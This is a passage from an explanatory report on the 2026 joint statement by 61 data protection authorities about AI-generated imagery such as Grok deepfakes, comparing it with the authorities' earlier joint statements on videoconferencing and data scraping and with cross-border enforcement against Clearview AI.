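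The signatories end by calling on organisations to engage with regulators, put safeguards in place "from the outset" and not let technology advance at the expense of privacy, dignity and safety. "From the outset" is the closest they come to asking for a risk assessment before launch, one of the legal duties at issue in the Irish inquiry.

### What the text leaves out

Brazil's demands of 11 February are a useful comparison because they concern the same kind of harm and came out only 12 days before the joint statement. Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority, Federal Public Prosecutor's Office, and National Consumer Secretariat* (2026) summarises them.

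| | Joint statement | Brazilian demands |
|---|---|---|
| Company named | None | X |
| Deadline | None | Immediate changes, with evidence due in five business days |
| Measure of success | None | Documents showing that the changes work |
| Replies | No request | Monthly reports to prosecutors |
| Penalty | None | Possible fines and court action |

The Brazilian authorities had already run into problems without such details. X answered their January recommendation by saying it had deleted thousands of posts and suspended hundreds of accounts, according to TRT World, but the authorities' own checks found that users could still generate sexualised deepfakes. They then asked for proof but set no numerical threshold for success.

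The joint statement may be vague for several reasons. The signatories work under different laws, and some cannot issue orders or fines, so they could hardly have threatened a common penalty. Naming X would also have been awkward for authorities with open cases. The ICO had said only three weeks earlier that it had not decided whether there was enough evidence of a breach. General wording also covers every other company with an image generator, but it doesn't require any particular company to respond. The statement ends with an email address for further information, but the signatories ask companies no questions.

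Some of the publicity was more pointed than the statement itself. Asia Business Daily's *International Data Protection Authorities Join Forces on Grok-Driven Deepfake Concerns* (2026), reporting the South Korean authority's announcement, called the statement a joint response to services "such as Grok". The ICO (2026) added in its own announcement that where companies had not met their obligations, "we will take action to protect the public". That warning was the ICO's own and does not appear in the joint statement. The ICO can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

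## How did 61 authorities come to sign, and who did not?

The ICO and 60 other authorities signed a joint statement, one of several ways privacy authorities can state a common position. These ways differ in how long they take, how many authorities must agree and whom the result represents.

### Ways to take a common position

A resolution is the Assembly's most formal kind of text and the slowest to adopt. Members vote on resolutions at the annual conference, so anyone who wanted one on the Grok pictures in January 2026 would have had to wait until November, with a draft due well before then. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Adopted Resolution on the GPA Rules & Procedures* (2024) raised the normal deadline for drafts from eight weeks before the conference to fourteen, although the consolidated rules that took effect the following month still set it at eight. A resolution represents the whole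 Assembly, but members who vote against it can have their dissent recorded.

The Global Privacy Assembly's *Adopted Resolution on Joint Statements on Emerging Global Issues* (2020) set out two faster procedures during the Covid-19 pandemic. One is a statement by the executive committee, for when the Assembly needs to publish something within days. The text must be uncontroversial, and the committee would normally agree on it unanimously. The committee tells the other members beforehand but doesn't need their consent.

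The other is a statement in the name of the whole Assembly, with the comment and opt-out periods described earlier. These add up to at least three weeks, or four if a heavily revised draft needs a second round of comments. Such a statement should explain the issue factually and set out the privacy principles "at a high-level only".

The Assembly appears to have published only the first kind. Its *Joint Statements* page lists three texts about the pandemic, all by the executive committee. They cover Covid-19 in general, contact tracing and the use of health data for travel. Individual authorities did not sign any of them, and the AI imagery statement isn't on the list.

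EU authorities can also take a position through the EDPB, whose members vote on texts at plenary meetings, 11 of which are scheduled for 2027. According to the EDPB (2026) minutes, 26 EU members voted in February 2026 for an opinion on proposed changes to EU digital law, and one abstained. A text can therefore become the EDPB's position even if a national authority votes against it. These positions carry more legal weight than the Assembly's because all the EU authorities enforce the same law, though an opinion is not an order to a company.

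A joint statement needs no vote at all. An authority that dislikes the text can decline to sign but can't stop the others.

| Form | Who has to agree | Minimum time | Whom it represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | A majority of votes cast, with one vote per country | Until the next annual conference | The Assembly |
| Executive committee statement | The committee | Days | The committee |
| Assembly statement | All members except those that opt out or abstain, up to 10% | Three weeks | The Assembly, with exceptions noted |
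| EDPB position | Usually a majority of EU members | Until the next plenary, or less by written procedure | The EDPB |
| Joint statement | Each signatory | None set | The signatories |

It isn't publicly known why the working group chose a joint statement. Speed alone doesn't explain it, because about eight weeks passed between the first wave of pictures and publication, which was long enough for an Assembly statement. But the working group could organise a joint statement without going through the executive committee. A joint statement also wasn't subject to the 10% limit on opt-outs and abstentions, under which about 14 of the Assembly's more than 130 members could have blocked a statement in its name. There is no sign that anybody tried for an Assembly statement first in 2026.

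### From draft to publication

The beginning and end of the signing process are documented, but much of the middle has to be inferred.

The two announcements by Hong Kong's authority differ slightly on who began the process. PCPD's *AI-Generated Harmful Imagery Raises Concerns Worldwide* (2026) describes the statement as "initiated and coordinated through" the working group. PCPD's *Privacy Commissioner Interviewed by Media to Explain the Global Joint Statement* (2026), published a day later, credits the office itself. Neither gives a starting date. The office was already contacting the organisation behind Grok in mid-January, so it may have approached the other co-chairs around then.

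The drafters are not publicly named. The five co-chairs are the most likely candidates, since they run the group and all of them signed. If drafting began after the pictures appeared, it took two months at most, whereas the data scraping statement took more than two years from closed session to publication. There is no public record of a closed session on AI imagery.

Guernsey's part is clearer. In ODPA's *Guernsey joins International Data Protection Authorities in signing Joint Statement*, Commissioner Brent Homan says his office had the opportunity to coordinate the initiative "alongside international partners". The contact address at the end of the statement also belongs to the Guernsey office, which is the group's secretariat. The office probably sent out the draft and collected the signatures, and it may have used the Assembly's secretariat in Manila to reach authorities outside the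 group.

No draft is public, so outsiders can't tell how long authorities had to reply or whether they could change the wording. This is normal for the Global Privacy Assembly, which keeps its draft resolutions and executive committee minutes on a members-only page, according to its June newsletter.

Each office then had to approve the text, and the names on the list suggest that they did so at quite different levels. All three of Ireland's commissioners signed, as did all five listed for the State of Mexico, one of Mexico's 32 federal entities. The head of international work signed for Norway, and the director of legal affairs signed for Burkina Faso. Uruguay gave only "Executive Council", and Mexico's federal unit named nobody. The names do not show whether a board voted or an official already had the authority to sign.

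The EDPB publishes minutes of its plenary meetings, but neither the February minutes nor the EDPB (2026) minutes for 10 March contain an item on the statement. Parts of both are redacted, and members can also settle matters in writing, so they may well have approved the statement without a public record. In its announcement, the EDPB linked the signature to its 2026–27 work programme, which has a section on global dialogue. Members had adopted that programme, with one vote against, at the February plenary, less than two weeks before the statement came out.

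Authorities on several continents published the statement on 23 February, and some evidently worked from a shared press text. The ICO's *International Data Protection Authorities issue joint statement on privacy risks* (2026) has the same title and opening sentence as the announcements by Malta's IDPC (2026) and Jersey's JOIC (2026).

Some offices adapted the shared wording, not always accurately. In Guernsey's version, the signatories "commit to sharing information" about their approaches, while in the statement they only "aim to" do so. Bermuda's privacy commissioner, PrivCom, attributed the statement to the Assembly in its headline, as did the EDPB.

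### Who signed

The list, as the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada published it, has 61 entries of four kinds.

| Kind of signatory | Number | Which |
|---|---|---|
| National authorities | 41 | 21 in Europe, 9 in the Americas, 6 in Africa, and 5 in Asia, the Middle East and Oceania |
| Authorities of territories or dependencies | 6 | Bermuda, Gibraltar, Guernsey, Hong Kong, Isle of Man, Jersey |
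| Authorities of regions, cities or free zones | 12 | Alberta, British Columbia, Newfoundland and Labrador, Quebec; the State of Mexico, Nuevo León; the Basque Country, Catalonia; Buenos Aires; Queensland; Abu Dhabi's and Dubai's financial free zones |
| EU bodies | 2 | EDPB, European Data Protection Supervisor |

Only 41 countries signed through a national authority, counting Kosovo as a country. Canada accounts for five of the 61 signatures, one federal and four provincial, and Mexico for three. At the Assembly's conference, each of those countries would have had a single vote. The headline of Jahangir's article wrongly refers to regulators in "61 Countries", although the article itself correctly refers to 61 authorities.

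A looser count still doesn't reach 61 countries. Australia, Spain and the United Arab Emirates had regional or free-zone signatories but no national one, and Hong Kong is part of China. Including those three countries and China brings the total to 45. Adding every other country whose authority belongs to the EDPB would bring it to 59, but most people would not take "61 countries" to include those.

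Other summaries contain related mistakes. Digital Watch's *EDPS and regulators unite to address misuse of AI imagery across jurisdictions* describes the European Data Protection Supervisor as joining authorities from 61 jurisdictions, which counts the supervisor twice. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authorities adopted joint statement on AI generated imagery* (2026) includes authorities "from Australia, Spain" among the signatories. That is true, but a reader would probably assume it means the national authorities.

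Thirteen of the 27 EU countries signed through their national authorities: Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Malta, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal and Slovenia. The other 14 are on the list only through EDPB chair Anu Talus, who signed for the Board to which all 27 belong. At least one of them, Estonia, considers this sufficient. Its authority told a journalist that it "is represented through the European Data Protection Board" (Iro, 2026, *Media request for Lexology Pro*).

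The chair's signature shows that the EDPB as an institution supports the text. It doesn't show whether each of the 14 agreed individually, since the Board can take positions over a minority's objections, or whether a particular authority plans to take part in the promised exchange of information. For a company, it may matter little whether an authority signed, because every EU authority enforces the GDPR either way.

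Singapore and Ecuador joined the Global Privacy Assembly only at its September 2025 conference, according to the accreditation resolution, and both signed the statement five months later. Jamaica joined at the same conference but did not sign.

### Who did not sign

No American body signed, although xAI has its headquarters in the United States. Jahangir points out that the country has no federal data protection regulator that could have joined. Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told her that the key issue was the lack of a federal privacy law.

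That explains why there is no obvious American signatory, but it doesn't rule one out. The Federal Trade Commission once co-chaired the working group. State regulators could also have signed, as regulators from four Canadian provinces did. California has its own privacy agency, and its attorney general was already investigating Grok. It isn't known whether the organisers approached any of these bodies.

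Three other absences are harder to explain, because the authorities concerned had supported joint statements before.

- Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission co-sponsored the 2020 resolution that set up the Assembly's procedures for statements.
- Australia's federal office was one of the two sponsors of that resolution, and it led the session that produced the data scraping statement. In 2026, Queensland's commissioner was the only Australian signatory.
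- Spain's national authority is represented only through the EDPB, although the Basque and Catalan authorities signed.

None of the three has a documented reason for not signing. An office might object to the wording, miss the deadline or prefer to publish something of its own, and a list of signatories would not show which. The Global Privacy Assembly's 2025 report on the working group shows that Australia and Spain were willing to sign such texts not long before, as both were among the sixteen signatories of the second data scraping statement in October 2024. Of the other fourteen, all but Morocco signed the 2026 statement, counting the successors of the Mexican and Monegasque authorities.

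South Africa did not sign either, although it had a seat on the Assembly's executive committee in 2026. Committee members evidently do not have to support a working group's statement.

A missing signature is poor evidence of how seriously a country took the problem. Indonesia and Malaysia are not on the list, but both restricted access to Grok in January, which was further than most signatories went.

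### Does a broad statement have to be vague?

The signatories' laws differ, which limits what they can jointly tell companies to do. If the statement had required platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours, for instance, some authorities might have had no legal basis for that deadline, while others might have thought it too long.

The way authorities join a statement also favours general wording. A majority can adopt a demanding resolution over objections, but authorities that object to a joint statement can decline to sign it, so each demanding sentence may reduce the number of signatories. Late changes are also awkward, because offices that have already approved the text may need to approve it again. Organisers who want many signatures quickly therefore have good reason to keep the text short and uncontroversial. This is an inference from the procedure, and the drafts might show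 that the text was general from the start.

Large groups of authorities can be specific when they share a law. In 2025, 32 European authorities collected answers from 764 organisations about how they handle requests to erase personal data. Nine of the authorities opened or continued formal investigations. In February 2026, the EDPB adopted a joint report with recommendations to organisations, to the authorities and to itself. The group was about half the size of the one that signed the AI imagery statement, but all its members were checking compliance with the same right.

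The 61 signatories have no such common law, but even an authority that can only make recommendations can ask a company how many removal requests it received last month and how quickly it dealt with them. The signatories could have asked the makers of image tools to answer a few such questions by a certain date, without claiming that the law required a reply. In this respect, the statement is probably vaguer than it had to be for 61 authorities to sign it. However, the working group has no staff of its own to read the answers.

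Authorities can also agree on a general text and leave the details to smaller groups. Guernsey, Jersey and the Isle of Man did this on a modest scale with their joint advisory, which tells people how to protect themselves and others from the misuse of AI-generated images. The sixteen signatories of the 2024 data scraping statement were also more specific than the 61 signatories in 2026. They told companies, for example, to review their safeguards regularly as scraping techniques improve, and to allow lawful scraping only under strict contracts. Australia and Spain signed that more detailed statement but not the more general one in 2026.

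A long list of signatures is still useful to the authorities themselves. Owen Bennett, a specialist in platform regulation, told Jahangir that by speaking together, the 61 regulators warn companies that they intend to share what they learn about those that don't cooperate. The sponsors of the 2020 resolution wanted to give members a text they could cite in their everyday work at home. That may matter most to smaller authorities. When the data protection office in Mauritius or Cabo Verde writes to a large AI company, it can now point to expectations that the French, German and British authorities have also signed up to.

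## What did the group's earlier joint statements achieve?

Members of the working group had twice sent technology companies a joint text before 2026. In 2020, six of them wrote to videoconferencing companies. In 2023, twelve published a statement on data scraping and sent it to the owners of the largest social media platforms. Both times, most of the companies responded, and the signatories used what they learned to write a more detailed follow-up. It is much harder to establish what the companies changed as a result, because nearly all the public information about their practices came from the companies themselves.

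### The letter to videoconferencing companies

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, schools, doctors and families came to depend on video calls, and strangers sometimes broke into them. On 21 July 2020, the privacy authorities of Australia, Canada, Gibraltar, Hong Kong, Switzerland and the United Kingdom responded with an open letter, *Joint statement on global privacy expectations of Video Teleconferencing companies* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2020). They sent it directly to Microsoft, Google, Cisco, Zoom and Houseparty, a video chat app.

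The six came together through the working group, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, and formed a subgroup for the project. They seem to have shared the work, and none is on record as the leader. Brent Homan, who now heads the Guernsey office, signed for Canada.

The letter contained five principles. On security, the signatories expected end-to-end encryption, which lets only the people in a call decode it, along with two-factor authentication and strong passwords. They wanted privacy-friendly default settings, such as muting new callers when they join. They also expected companies to consider users they had not planned for, such as schoolchildren and patients, and to be open about what data they collect and who receives it. People in a call should, they said, be able to see when the host is recording it or tracking their attention. The signatories invited replies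 by 30 September 2020.

Microsoft, Google, Cisco and Zoom replied, but Houseparty did not. The signatories announced this on 24 December, called the four replies "encouraging", asked for more supporting detail and urged Houseparty to respond. The Australian authority, OAIC, published its version of the announcement as *Update to the joint statement on global privacy expectations of video teleconferencing* (2020).

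Houseparty never contacted the group, but it gave detailed answers to the ICO, which was making separate enquiries and recommended steps to improve the company's compliance with the GDPR. Houseparty may have found its own regulator's questions harder to ignore than a letter from six authorities, even after they had publicly named it. In September 2021 the company announced that it would shut the service down for business reasons, which left little time for the ICO's recommendations to take effect.

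According to the Global Privacy Assembly's 2021 report on the working group, the subgroup held video calls with the other four companies in April and May 2021, with a different authority chairing each call. The authorities had picked topics from the written replies, including encryption and outside contractors' use of data. Some of the companies demonstrated how their safeguards worked.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada published the closing report, *Observations following the joint statement on global privacy expectations of video teleconferencing* (2021), on 27 October 2021. Much of it lists good practices for the rest of the industry to copy. Companies described paying outsiders who find security flaws, requiring passwords by default and holding new arrivals in a virtual waiting room. One tool searched social media for publicly posted meeting details and warned the host.

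The signatories also recommended that companies tell users where their data is stored, let them choose the location where possible, and use personal information for targeted advertising only if users have opted in.

The signatories cautioned that they had not formally investigated the platforms and that their examples relate "solely to what was reported" to them. They also didn't examine in any detail the use of video calls in schools and medicine, which had been among their main worries in 2020.

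Encryption is the one subject on which the original demand and the outcome are fairly easy to compare. In 2020, the signatories thought providers should generally have end-to-end encryption as standard. Fifteen months later, they welcomed its "development or implementation" in certain circumstances and recommended making it available to all users, including those with free accounts. They wanted it on by default only for sensitive one-on-one calls such as medical appointments. They also acknowledged that it prevents people from joining by phone and disables transcription. The companies had evidently not fully met the original expectation, and the signatories had partly relaxed it.

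In their 2021 report, the co-chairs judged the project "effective and proportionate in helping to improve privacy practices" across the industry. They gave no example of a company changing a product because of the letter. The companies were also under pressure from users and the press at the time, so it is difficult to credit any improvement to the six authorities. The signatories more modestly called the project a "cooperative compliance initiative" in an award entry published by the Global Privacy Assembly (2021). The co-chairs recommended the same approach for other new problems, and the group was already discussing the next problem.

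### The first data scraping statement

The data scraping project grew out of closed sessions that the Hong Kong and Australian authorities led in 2021. Canada and Australia co-led the resulting subgroup, according to Canadian official Michael Maguire in the Global Privacy Assembly's *Newsletter May 2024* (2024).

The subgroup made slow progress on a letter about the minimum measures that websites should take. By July 2022 it had outlined the letter, but members were still settling its scope, according to the Global Privacy Assembly's report for that year. Canada and Australia circulated the final draft in July 2023, the Assembly reported a month later.

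Twelve authorities published the text on 24 August 2023. They came from Argentina, Australia, Canada, Colombia, Hong Kong, Jersey, Mexico, Morocco, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint statement on data scraping and the protection of privacy* (2023), they named the six companies to which they had sent it:

- Alphabet, for YouTube
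- ByteDance, for TikTok
- Meta, for Facebook, Instagram and Threads
- Microsoft, for LinkedIn
- Sina, for Weibo
- X Corp., for X

The statements' main legal point was that privacy law still protects information that anyone can see. A scraper who copies public profiles may be breaking that law, but the platform hosting the profiles also has a duty to protect them. The signatories added that in many countries, mass scraping can count as a data breach that a company has to report. This makes it harder for a platform to claim that it is only the scraper's victim.

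Scraping can cause harm even when the information is ordinary. Criminals can use scraped names and contact details to write convincing scam messages or apply for loans in someone else's name. Companies can use scraped pictures to build facial recognition databases. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Social media companies should take steps to prevent unlawful data scraping* (2023) cites the office's earlier finding that Clearview's scraping of billions of images amounted to mass surveillance of Canadians.

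No single safeguard stops all scraping, so the signatories recommended a combination suited to the sensitivity of the information. Their suggestions were practical:

- making a team or particular employees responsible for the problem;
- limiting how many profiles one account can visit in an hour or a day;
- watching for new accounts that look up other users unusually fast;
- detecting automated visitors, for example with puzzles meant to tell people from software, and blocking their internet addresses;
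- demanding that scrapers stop and delete the data, and going to court if necessary;
- telling regulators and affected users when the law treats the incident as a breach.

The signatories also recommended that companies test these controls regularly and collect figures on scraping incidents. Most of the recommendations use the word "should", but the signatories pointed out that many are explicit legal duties in particular countries. A company that declined to answer the statement could therefore still face an investigation over the same safeguards.

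The signatories invited the companies to show within a month how they met these expectations. They planned to share the replies among themselves and said they might publish them.

### What the companies told the authorities

Canada led the discussions with the companies, in writing and online, according to the Global Privacy Assembly's 2024 report on the group. The Canadian office gave the most precise account of the companies' response in its prize nomination for the project, the *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2024 Entry Form* (2024), where it reported a "fruitful dialogue" with five of the six.

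It did not name the five companies, and the signatories later referred only to "several" companies in their own statement, so outsiders can't tell whether X, for example, took part. The signatories described the companies' answers in general terms and didn't attribute any of them to a particular company. This may have helped the companies to speak openly, but it means that nobody outside the talks can check a company's answers against its conduct.

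The *Concluding joint statement on data scraping and the protection of privacy* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2024) summarises the companies' answers. The companies generally said that they already had many of the recommended measures, including dedicated staff, limits on visits and legal action against scrapers. They also described measures that were not on the list, such as giving accounts random web addresses so that a scraper can't guess the next one, and varying the design of pages to confuse automated tools.

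The companies said that scrapers were using AI to imitate real users, and that they were using AI themselves to detect the scrapers. A patient scraper who visits only a few profiles can look just like an ordinary user, and strict controls may annoy or lock out real users. The signatories accepted that no combination of safeguards will catch everything, but thought that a good combination can be particularly effective against large-scale scraping.

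Several companies said that they let third parties collect data in bulk in some circumstances, for their own or the third parties' commercial benefit. Their contracts generally require the recipients to obey the law, but the companies admitted that it can be hard to tell whether the recipients use the data only for the permitted purposes. These are probably the companies' most credible answers, since the companies had little reason to invent a weakness in their own controls.

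Two organisations that were not on the original list contacted the authorities. One was a commercial scraping company, which the signatories did not name. It explained what it was doing to collect public data lawfully. The other was the Mitigating Unauthorized Scraping Alliance, which describes itself as uniting industry and regulators against scraping, according to the footnotes in the Hong Kong authority's copy of the second statement, PCPD's *Concluding joint statement on data scraping and the protection of privacy* (2024).

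The alliance disagreed with the authorities about who was responsible. In April 2024, it joined the British, Canadian and Australian regulators on a conference panel moderated by Homan. The law firm Venable published an account of the panel, *MUSA+IEWG Panel at the IAPP Global Privacy Summit 2024 (GPS24)* (2024). Venable's lawyer David Patariu, who represented the alliance, argued that scrapers victimise social media companies and that regulators should pursue the scrapers and the marketplaces for scraped data. The alliance considers unauthorised scraping an abuse of a service and thinks it should not count as a data breach.

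The industry seems to have persuaded the authorities that scrapers are hard to detect, but not to have changed their reading of the law. According to Venable, one Canadian regulator said she had not realised how hard it was to tell a scraper from a user. The signatories later listed this among the companies' real challenges and said the companies were motivated to prevent unauthorised scraping. But they repeated that platforms have a duty to protect the data and that, in their view, mass scraping can be a reportable breach.

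### What the second statement added

Guernsey and Spain endorsed the first statement after its publication. Monaco and Israel joined for the second, published on 28 October 2024, bringing the total to sixteen authorities. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's announcement, *Global privacy authorities issue follow-up joint statement on data scraping* (2024), overstates the total by one when it refers to the Canadian commissioner and "16 other" authorities.

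The section on contracts is a good example of what the authorities gained from the talks. The signatories heard that companies often just tell third parties to obey the law, and wrote that such a clause is not enough. A contract could specify which data the other party may collect, what it may do with them and what happens if it breaks the rules. The platform should check and enforce compliance. A well-written contract doesn't by itself make the collection lawful, because the platform also needs a legal basis for allowing it and, in some countries, the users' consent.

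Some of the other additions concern controlled access to data. Researchers may want large amounts of public data, and the EU's Digital Services Act can require large platforms to provide it. The signatories recommended an application programming interface (API), which lets one computer system request data from another. The platform issues the credentials and can log each request, so it has more control than when software copies its web pages. They also warned that not every privacy law has an exception for research.

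The group extended its expectations to small and medium-sized companies. These companies can use cheaper tools or hire a specialist, but they remain responsible for the result. They should also avoid publishing more sensitive information than they can protect.

The section on AI training went furthest beyond the first statement, which dealt with outsiders taking data from platforms. During the talks, the authorities also asked the companies about their own scraping and about training large language models on scraped data. The signatories then wrote that any organisation using scraped data, or data from its own platform, to develop generative AI must comply with privacy law and any AI-specific law. They also called on companies to follow international guidance, including a resolution on generative AI that the Assembly adopted in 2023.

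A social media company already holds its users' posts and pictures, so blocking outside scrapers does not limit the company's own use of them. The signatories said that privacy law applies to that use too.

But the statements reported almost nothing about what the companies were doing. They didn't say which companies trained models on users' posts, what legal basis those companies relied on, or whether users could object. They noted that privacy laws determine "whether and to what extent" companies may use personal data for AI, but didn't say what any particular law allowed. A company already training on its users' posts would have learned that regulators were interested, but not whether it had to stop.

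The signatories ended by thanking the companies for their openness, which had allowed the signatories to set out expectations without "formal, resource-intensive enforcement action". They also warned that companies without adequate safeguards could still face such action. In its award entry, Canada called this kind of work "soft enforcement".

### Guidance on stolen passwords and facial recognition

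The group's other texts from this period are closer to ordinary guidance. The work on credential stuffing, the reuse of stolen passwords, started with a closed session led by Gibraltar in March 2021. Six members wanted to continue, so they surveyed other authorities and consulted security experts, companies and government cybersecurity agencies. On 27 June 2022, the Assembly published the resulting guidelines for organisations and advice for the public, including a short video. The six members did not address particular companies or ask anyone to reply.

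The principles on facial recognition came from a more ambitious plan. The Assembly asked for them in a 2020 resolution. More than 35 authorities answered a survey about their experience with the technology, and the drafters also consulted developers, users, lawmakers and civil society groups. Under the resulting strict principles, organisations should carefully assess the technology's risks and be able to demonstrate that they comply with the law.

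Under the 2021 plan, the enforcement and AI working groups would then promote the principles, evaluate how industry applied them and report on what they had learned. Such a report could have shown whether principles like these have any effect. The enforcement group's annual reports for 2024 and 2025 don't mention one, though the AI group may have taken over the task.

### How the projects compare

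| Project | Named addressees | Replies requested | Follow-up meetings | Closing report | Evidence of changed practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Videoconferencing letter, 2020 | Five companies | By 30 September 2020 | Video calls with four companies | October 2021 | Companies' own accounts and some demonstrations; no change traced to the letter |
| Data scraping statement, 2023 | Six companies | Within one month | Written and online exchanges; dialogue with five companies | October 2024 | Companies' own accounts, largely of measures they said they already had |
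| Credential stuffing guidance, 2022 | None | No | None reported after publication | None reported | None reported |
| Facial recognition principles, 2022 | None | No | Promotion to industry planned | Planned, but not mentioned in the 2024 or 2025 annual report | None reported |

Asking named companies for replies seems to have helped start discussions with them. Although the requests had no legal force, four of the five companies answered in 2020, and five of the six entered into dialogue after the 2023 statement. Two projects are too few to prove that the requests prompted the responses, and large companies may have other reasons to stay on good terms with regulators. But because the companies were named, the authorities knew which replies to expect, and in 2020 they could publicly point out who had not replied.

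### How strong is the evidence of change?

The evidence that the earlier statements changed practice is weak. On scraping, the companies said they had already put many of the recommended measures in place. If so, the signatories had largely described what large platforms were already doing. They acknowledged in 2023 that they were building on existing controls. Smaller websites may have learned more from the list than the six companies that received it, but no survey has measured whether they adopted the measures.

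The second statement doesn't report how many scraping attempts each platform detected, how many profiles scrapers obtained or how these numbers changed after August 2023. The signatories could have asked for these figures, since they had told companies to collect data on scraping incidents. The figures would have been imperfect, because a platform that gets better at detection may report more incidents, but they would have given outsiders something to compare.

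The working group measured its success mainly by attention. In the 2024 annual report, the co-chairs mentioned press coverage, conference panels and a reference in an OECD publication. These show that people in the field noticed the statement, which is useful if the purpose is to spread a common reading of the law, but they don't show that scraping became harder.

Later court cases do not settle the question either. On 18 November 2024, three weeks after the second statement, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on the Facebook scraping incident that had led to the group's first session on the subject. It held that people can claim compensation for losing control of their data even if nobody has misused them, and suggested that around €100 might be appropriate. Paying that amount to millions of users could give a platform a strong financial reason to prevent scraping. But the scraping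 took place in 2018 and 2019, so the ruling does not show whether safeguards improved after 2023.

A dispute over AI training allows a more direct comparison between a joint statement and action by a single regulator. In August 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission went to the Irish High Court over X's use of European users' public posts to train Grok. Within days, X agreed to suspend its use of posts collected between May and the start of August, and it made the commitment permanent in September. One authority with jurisdiction thus obtained a specific promise in court from one of the six companies that had received the scraping statement. In October, the sixteen signatories published a general reminder on the same subject, which applied to companies in all their countries, whereas X's commitment protected only people in Europe.

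The authorities learned about the contracts for bulk access and had to think harder about encryption, which improved their second texts. For an office with few technical staff, a year of discussions led by Canada was probably an efficient way to get that knowledge. The companies learned what a group of regulators expected, which could make it harder for them to plead ignorance in a later case.

### Which of these features the 2026 statement shares

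In the AI imagery statement, as in the earlier ones, the signatories remind companies of existing law, list some principles and reserve the right to act separately. This time they included Ireland's authority, which leads EU cases against X and had signed neither of the scraping statements.

The 2026 joint statement on AI-generated imagery leaves out most of what made the earlier projects possible to follow up. It names no company, asks for no replies and announces no meetings or closing report. Its principles are also less specific than the list of controls against scraping, so it would be harder to ask a company which principles it had carried out.

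The lack of a promised closing report is the least significant of these omissions, because the 2020 and 2023 signatories did not promise one at the outset either. They announced their second texts only after companies had begun to respond. The 2026 signatories could still write to the makers of image tools, and not all 61 would need to join each call. Six authorities took turns on such calls in 2021, and Canada led the talks on scraping for the others.

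Some signatories have less need for voluntary answers from X and xAI because they had already opened formal investigations of one or both companies. Those investigations may produce better evidence than the earlier talks did, but they don't cover the many other companies that offer AI image tools. The group didn't send those companies a letter or a list of questions.

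## Why is it hard to enforce privacy law against an AI company abroad?

A formal investigation gives an authority more leverage than a letter, but the authority has to get through three steps before a foreign company changes anything. It must show that it has jurisdiction, meaning that its law applies to the company. It must then find that the company broke that law. Finally, it has to make the company pay the fine or obey the order. A company can dispute jurisdiction for years, and one with no office, staff or money in the country may ignore the fine or order.

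### When a law applies to a foreign company

The GDPR and the UK's version of it apply to a company that has an office or other establishment in the territory and handles personal data as part of that establishment's activities. They also cover a company without one if it offers goods or services to people in the territory or monitors their behaviour there. To identify an offer, authorities look for signs that the company wanted those customers, such as prices in the local currency, since a website that people there can open is not enough by itself.

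Canadian courts ask whether the company's activities have a real and substantial connection to the place whose law is at issue. Australian privacy law covers foreign companies that carry on business in Australia.

Jurisdiction should usually be the easy part of enforcing privacy law against a popular image generator. A company that sells subscriptions to people in France is offering them a service, wherever its servers are. Jurisdiction is harder to establish over a company that collects people's data without selling them anything. With small apps, an authority may have jurisdiction over an anonymous owner but no address to write to.

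### Clearview AI

Clearview AI is an American company that copies pictures of faces from public websites and turns each face into a numerical code. A client, usually a police force or another government agency, uploads a photograph and receives similar faces from Clearview's database, with links to the pages they came from. The people in the pictures haven't agreed to this, and most don't know about it. Authorities in at least seven countries have found that the company broke their privacy laws.

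| Country | Decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Joint findings in February 2021; orders by three provinces in December 2021 | Clearview had already left the market; courts upheld two of the orders, and Clearview appealed |
| Australia | Order in October 2021 to stop collecting pictures and destroy those it held; no fine | A tribunal largely upheld the decision in 2023; the authority stopped pursuing the company in August 2024 |
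| Italy | €20 million fine, 2022 | No known payment |
| United Kingdom | £7.55 million fine and a deletion order, May 2022 | Jurisdiction still in dispute in late 2026 |
| Greece | €20 million fine, July 2022 | No known payment |
| France | €20 million fine, October 2022 | A further €5.2 million in 2023 for not complying; no known payment |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million fine, announced in September 2024 | Clearview filed no objection; no known payment |

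Canada's federal privacy commissioner and its counterparts in British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec began investigating Clearview together in early 2020. Clearview stopped offering its service in Canada that July, before the investigation ended. The four authorities recommended that it stay out of Canada, stop collecting pictures of people there and delete the ones it had. Clearview replied that it had already left, and that the other recommendations were unjustified and impossible to carry out. The three provincial authorities, which can issue orders, then turned the recommendations into orders.

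In an Illinois lawsuit, Clearview had agreed to take steps to stop collecting residents' faces and to block clients from searching the ones it already held. When British Columbia's commissioner asked about that agreement, the company said it could not do the same for British Columbia but didn't explain why.

On 18 February 2026, five days before the AI imagery statement, the Court of Appeal for British Columbia upheld the province's order against Clearview in *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)*. Clearview had argued that it no longer had clients in the province, and that if the law applied to it, it would also apply to anyone who collected a single photograph from there. The judges replied that Clearview collected images of faces systematically and on a huge scale, with about 30 billion by 2023, and that its business depended on collecting them everywhere.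 Clearview itself said it couldn't exclude British Columbia. The judges also held that a company does not escape a regulator by leaving the market during an investigation.

The order requires Clearview to make only "best efforts" to stop collecting faces from the province and to delete those it has. Clearview called this too vague to enforce. The judges thought the wording reasonable, since the company would have to discuss with the commissioner what it could do. This flexibility leaves room for another long argument about whether Clearview has complied.

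In April 2026, Clearview asked the Supreme Court of Canada for permission to appeal in *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026). The docket showed no decision by early June. An Alberta court had upheld that province's order in May 2025, according to the law firm Miller Thomson's *Recent decision marks a new era for Alberta's privacy laws*. Clearview appealed that ruling too, and the Alberta privacy commissioner's *Judicial Reviews* (2021) page lists a hearing for 9 October 2026. The Quebec case had no ruling on its merits when the Ontario Bar Association's *Scraping the Surface* reviewed the litigation.

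### Six years on jurisdiction in the UK

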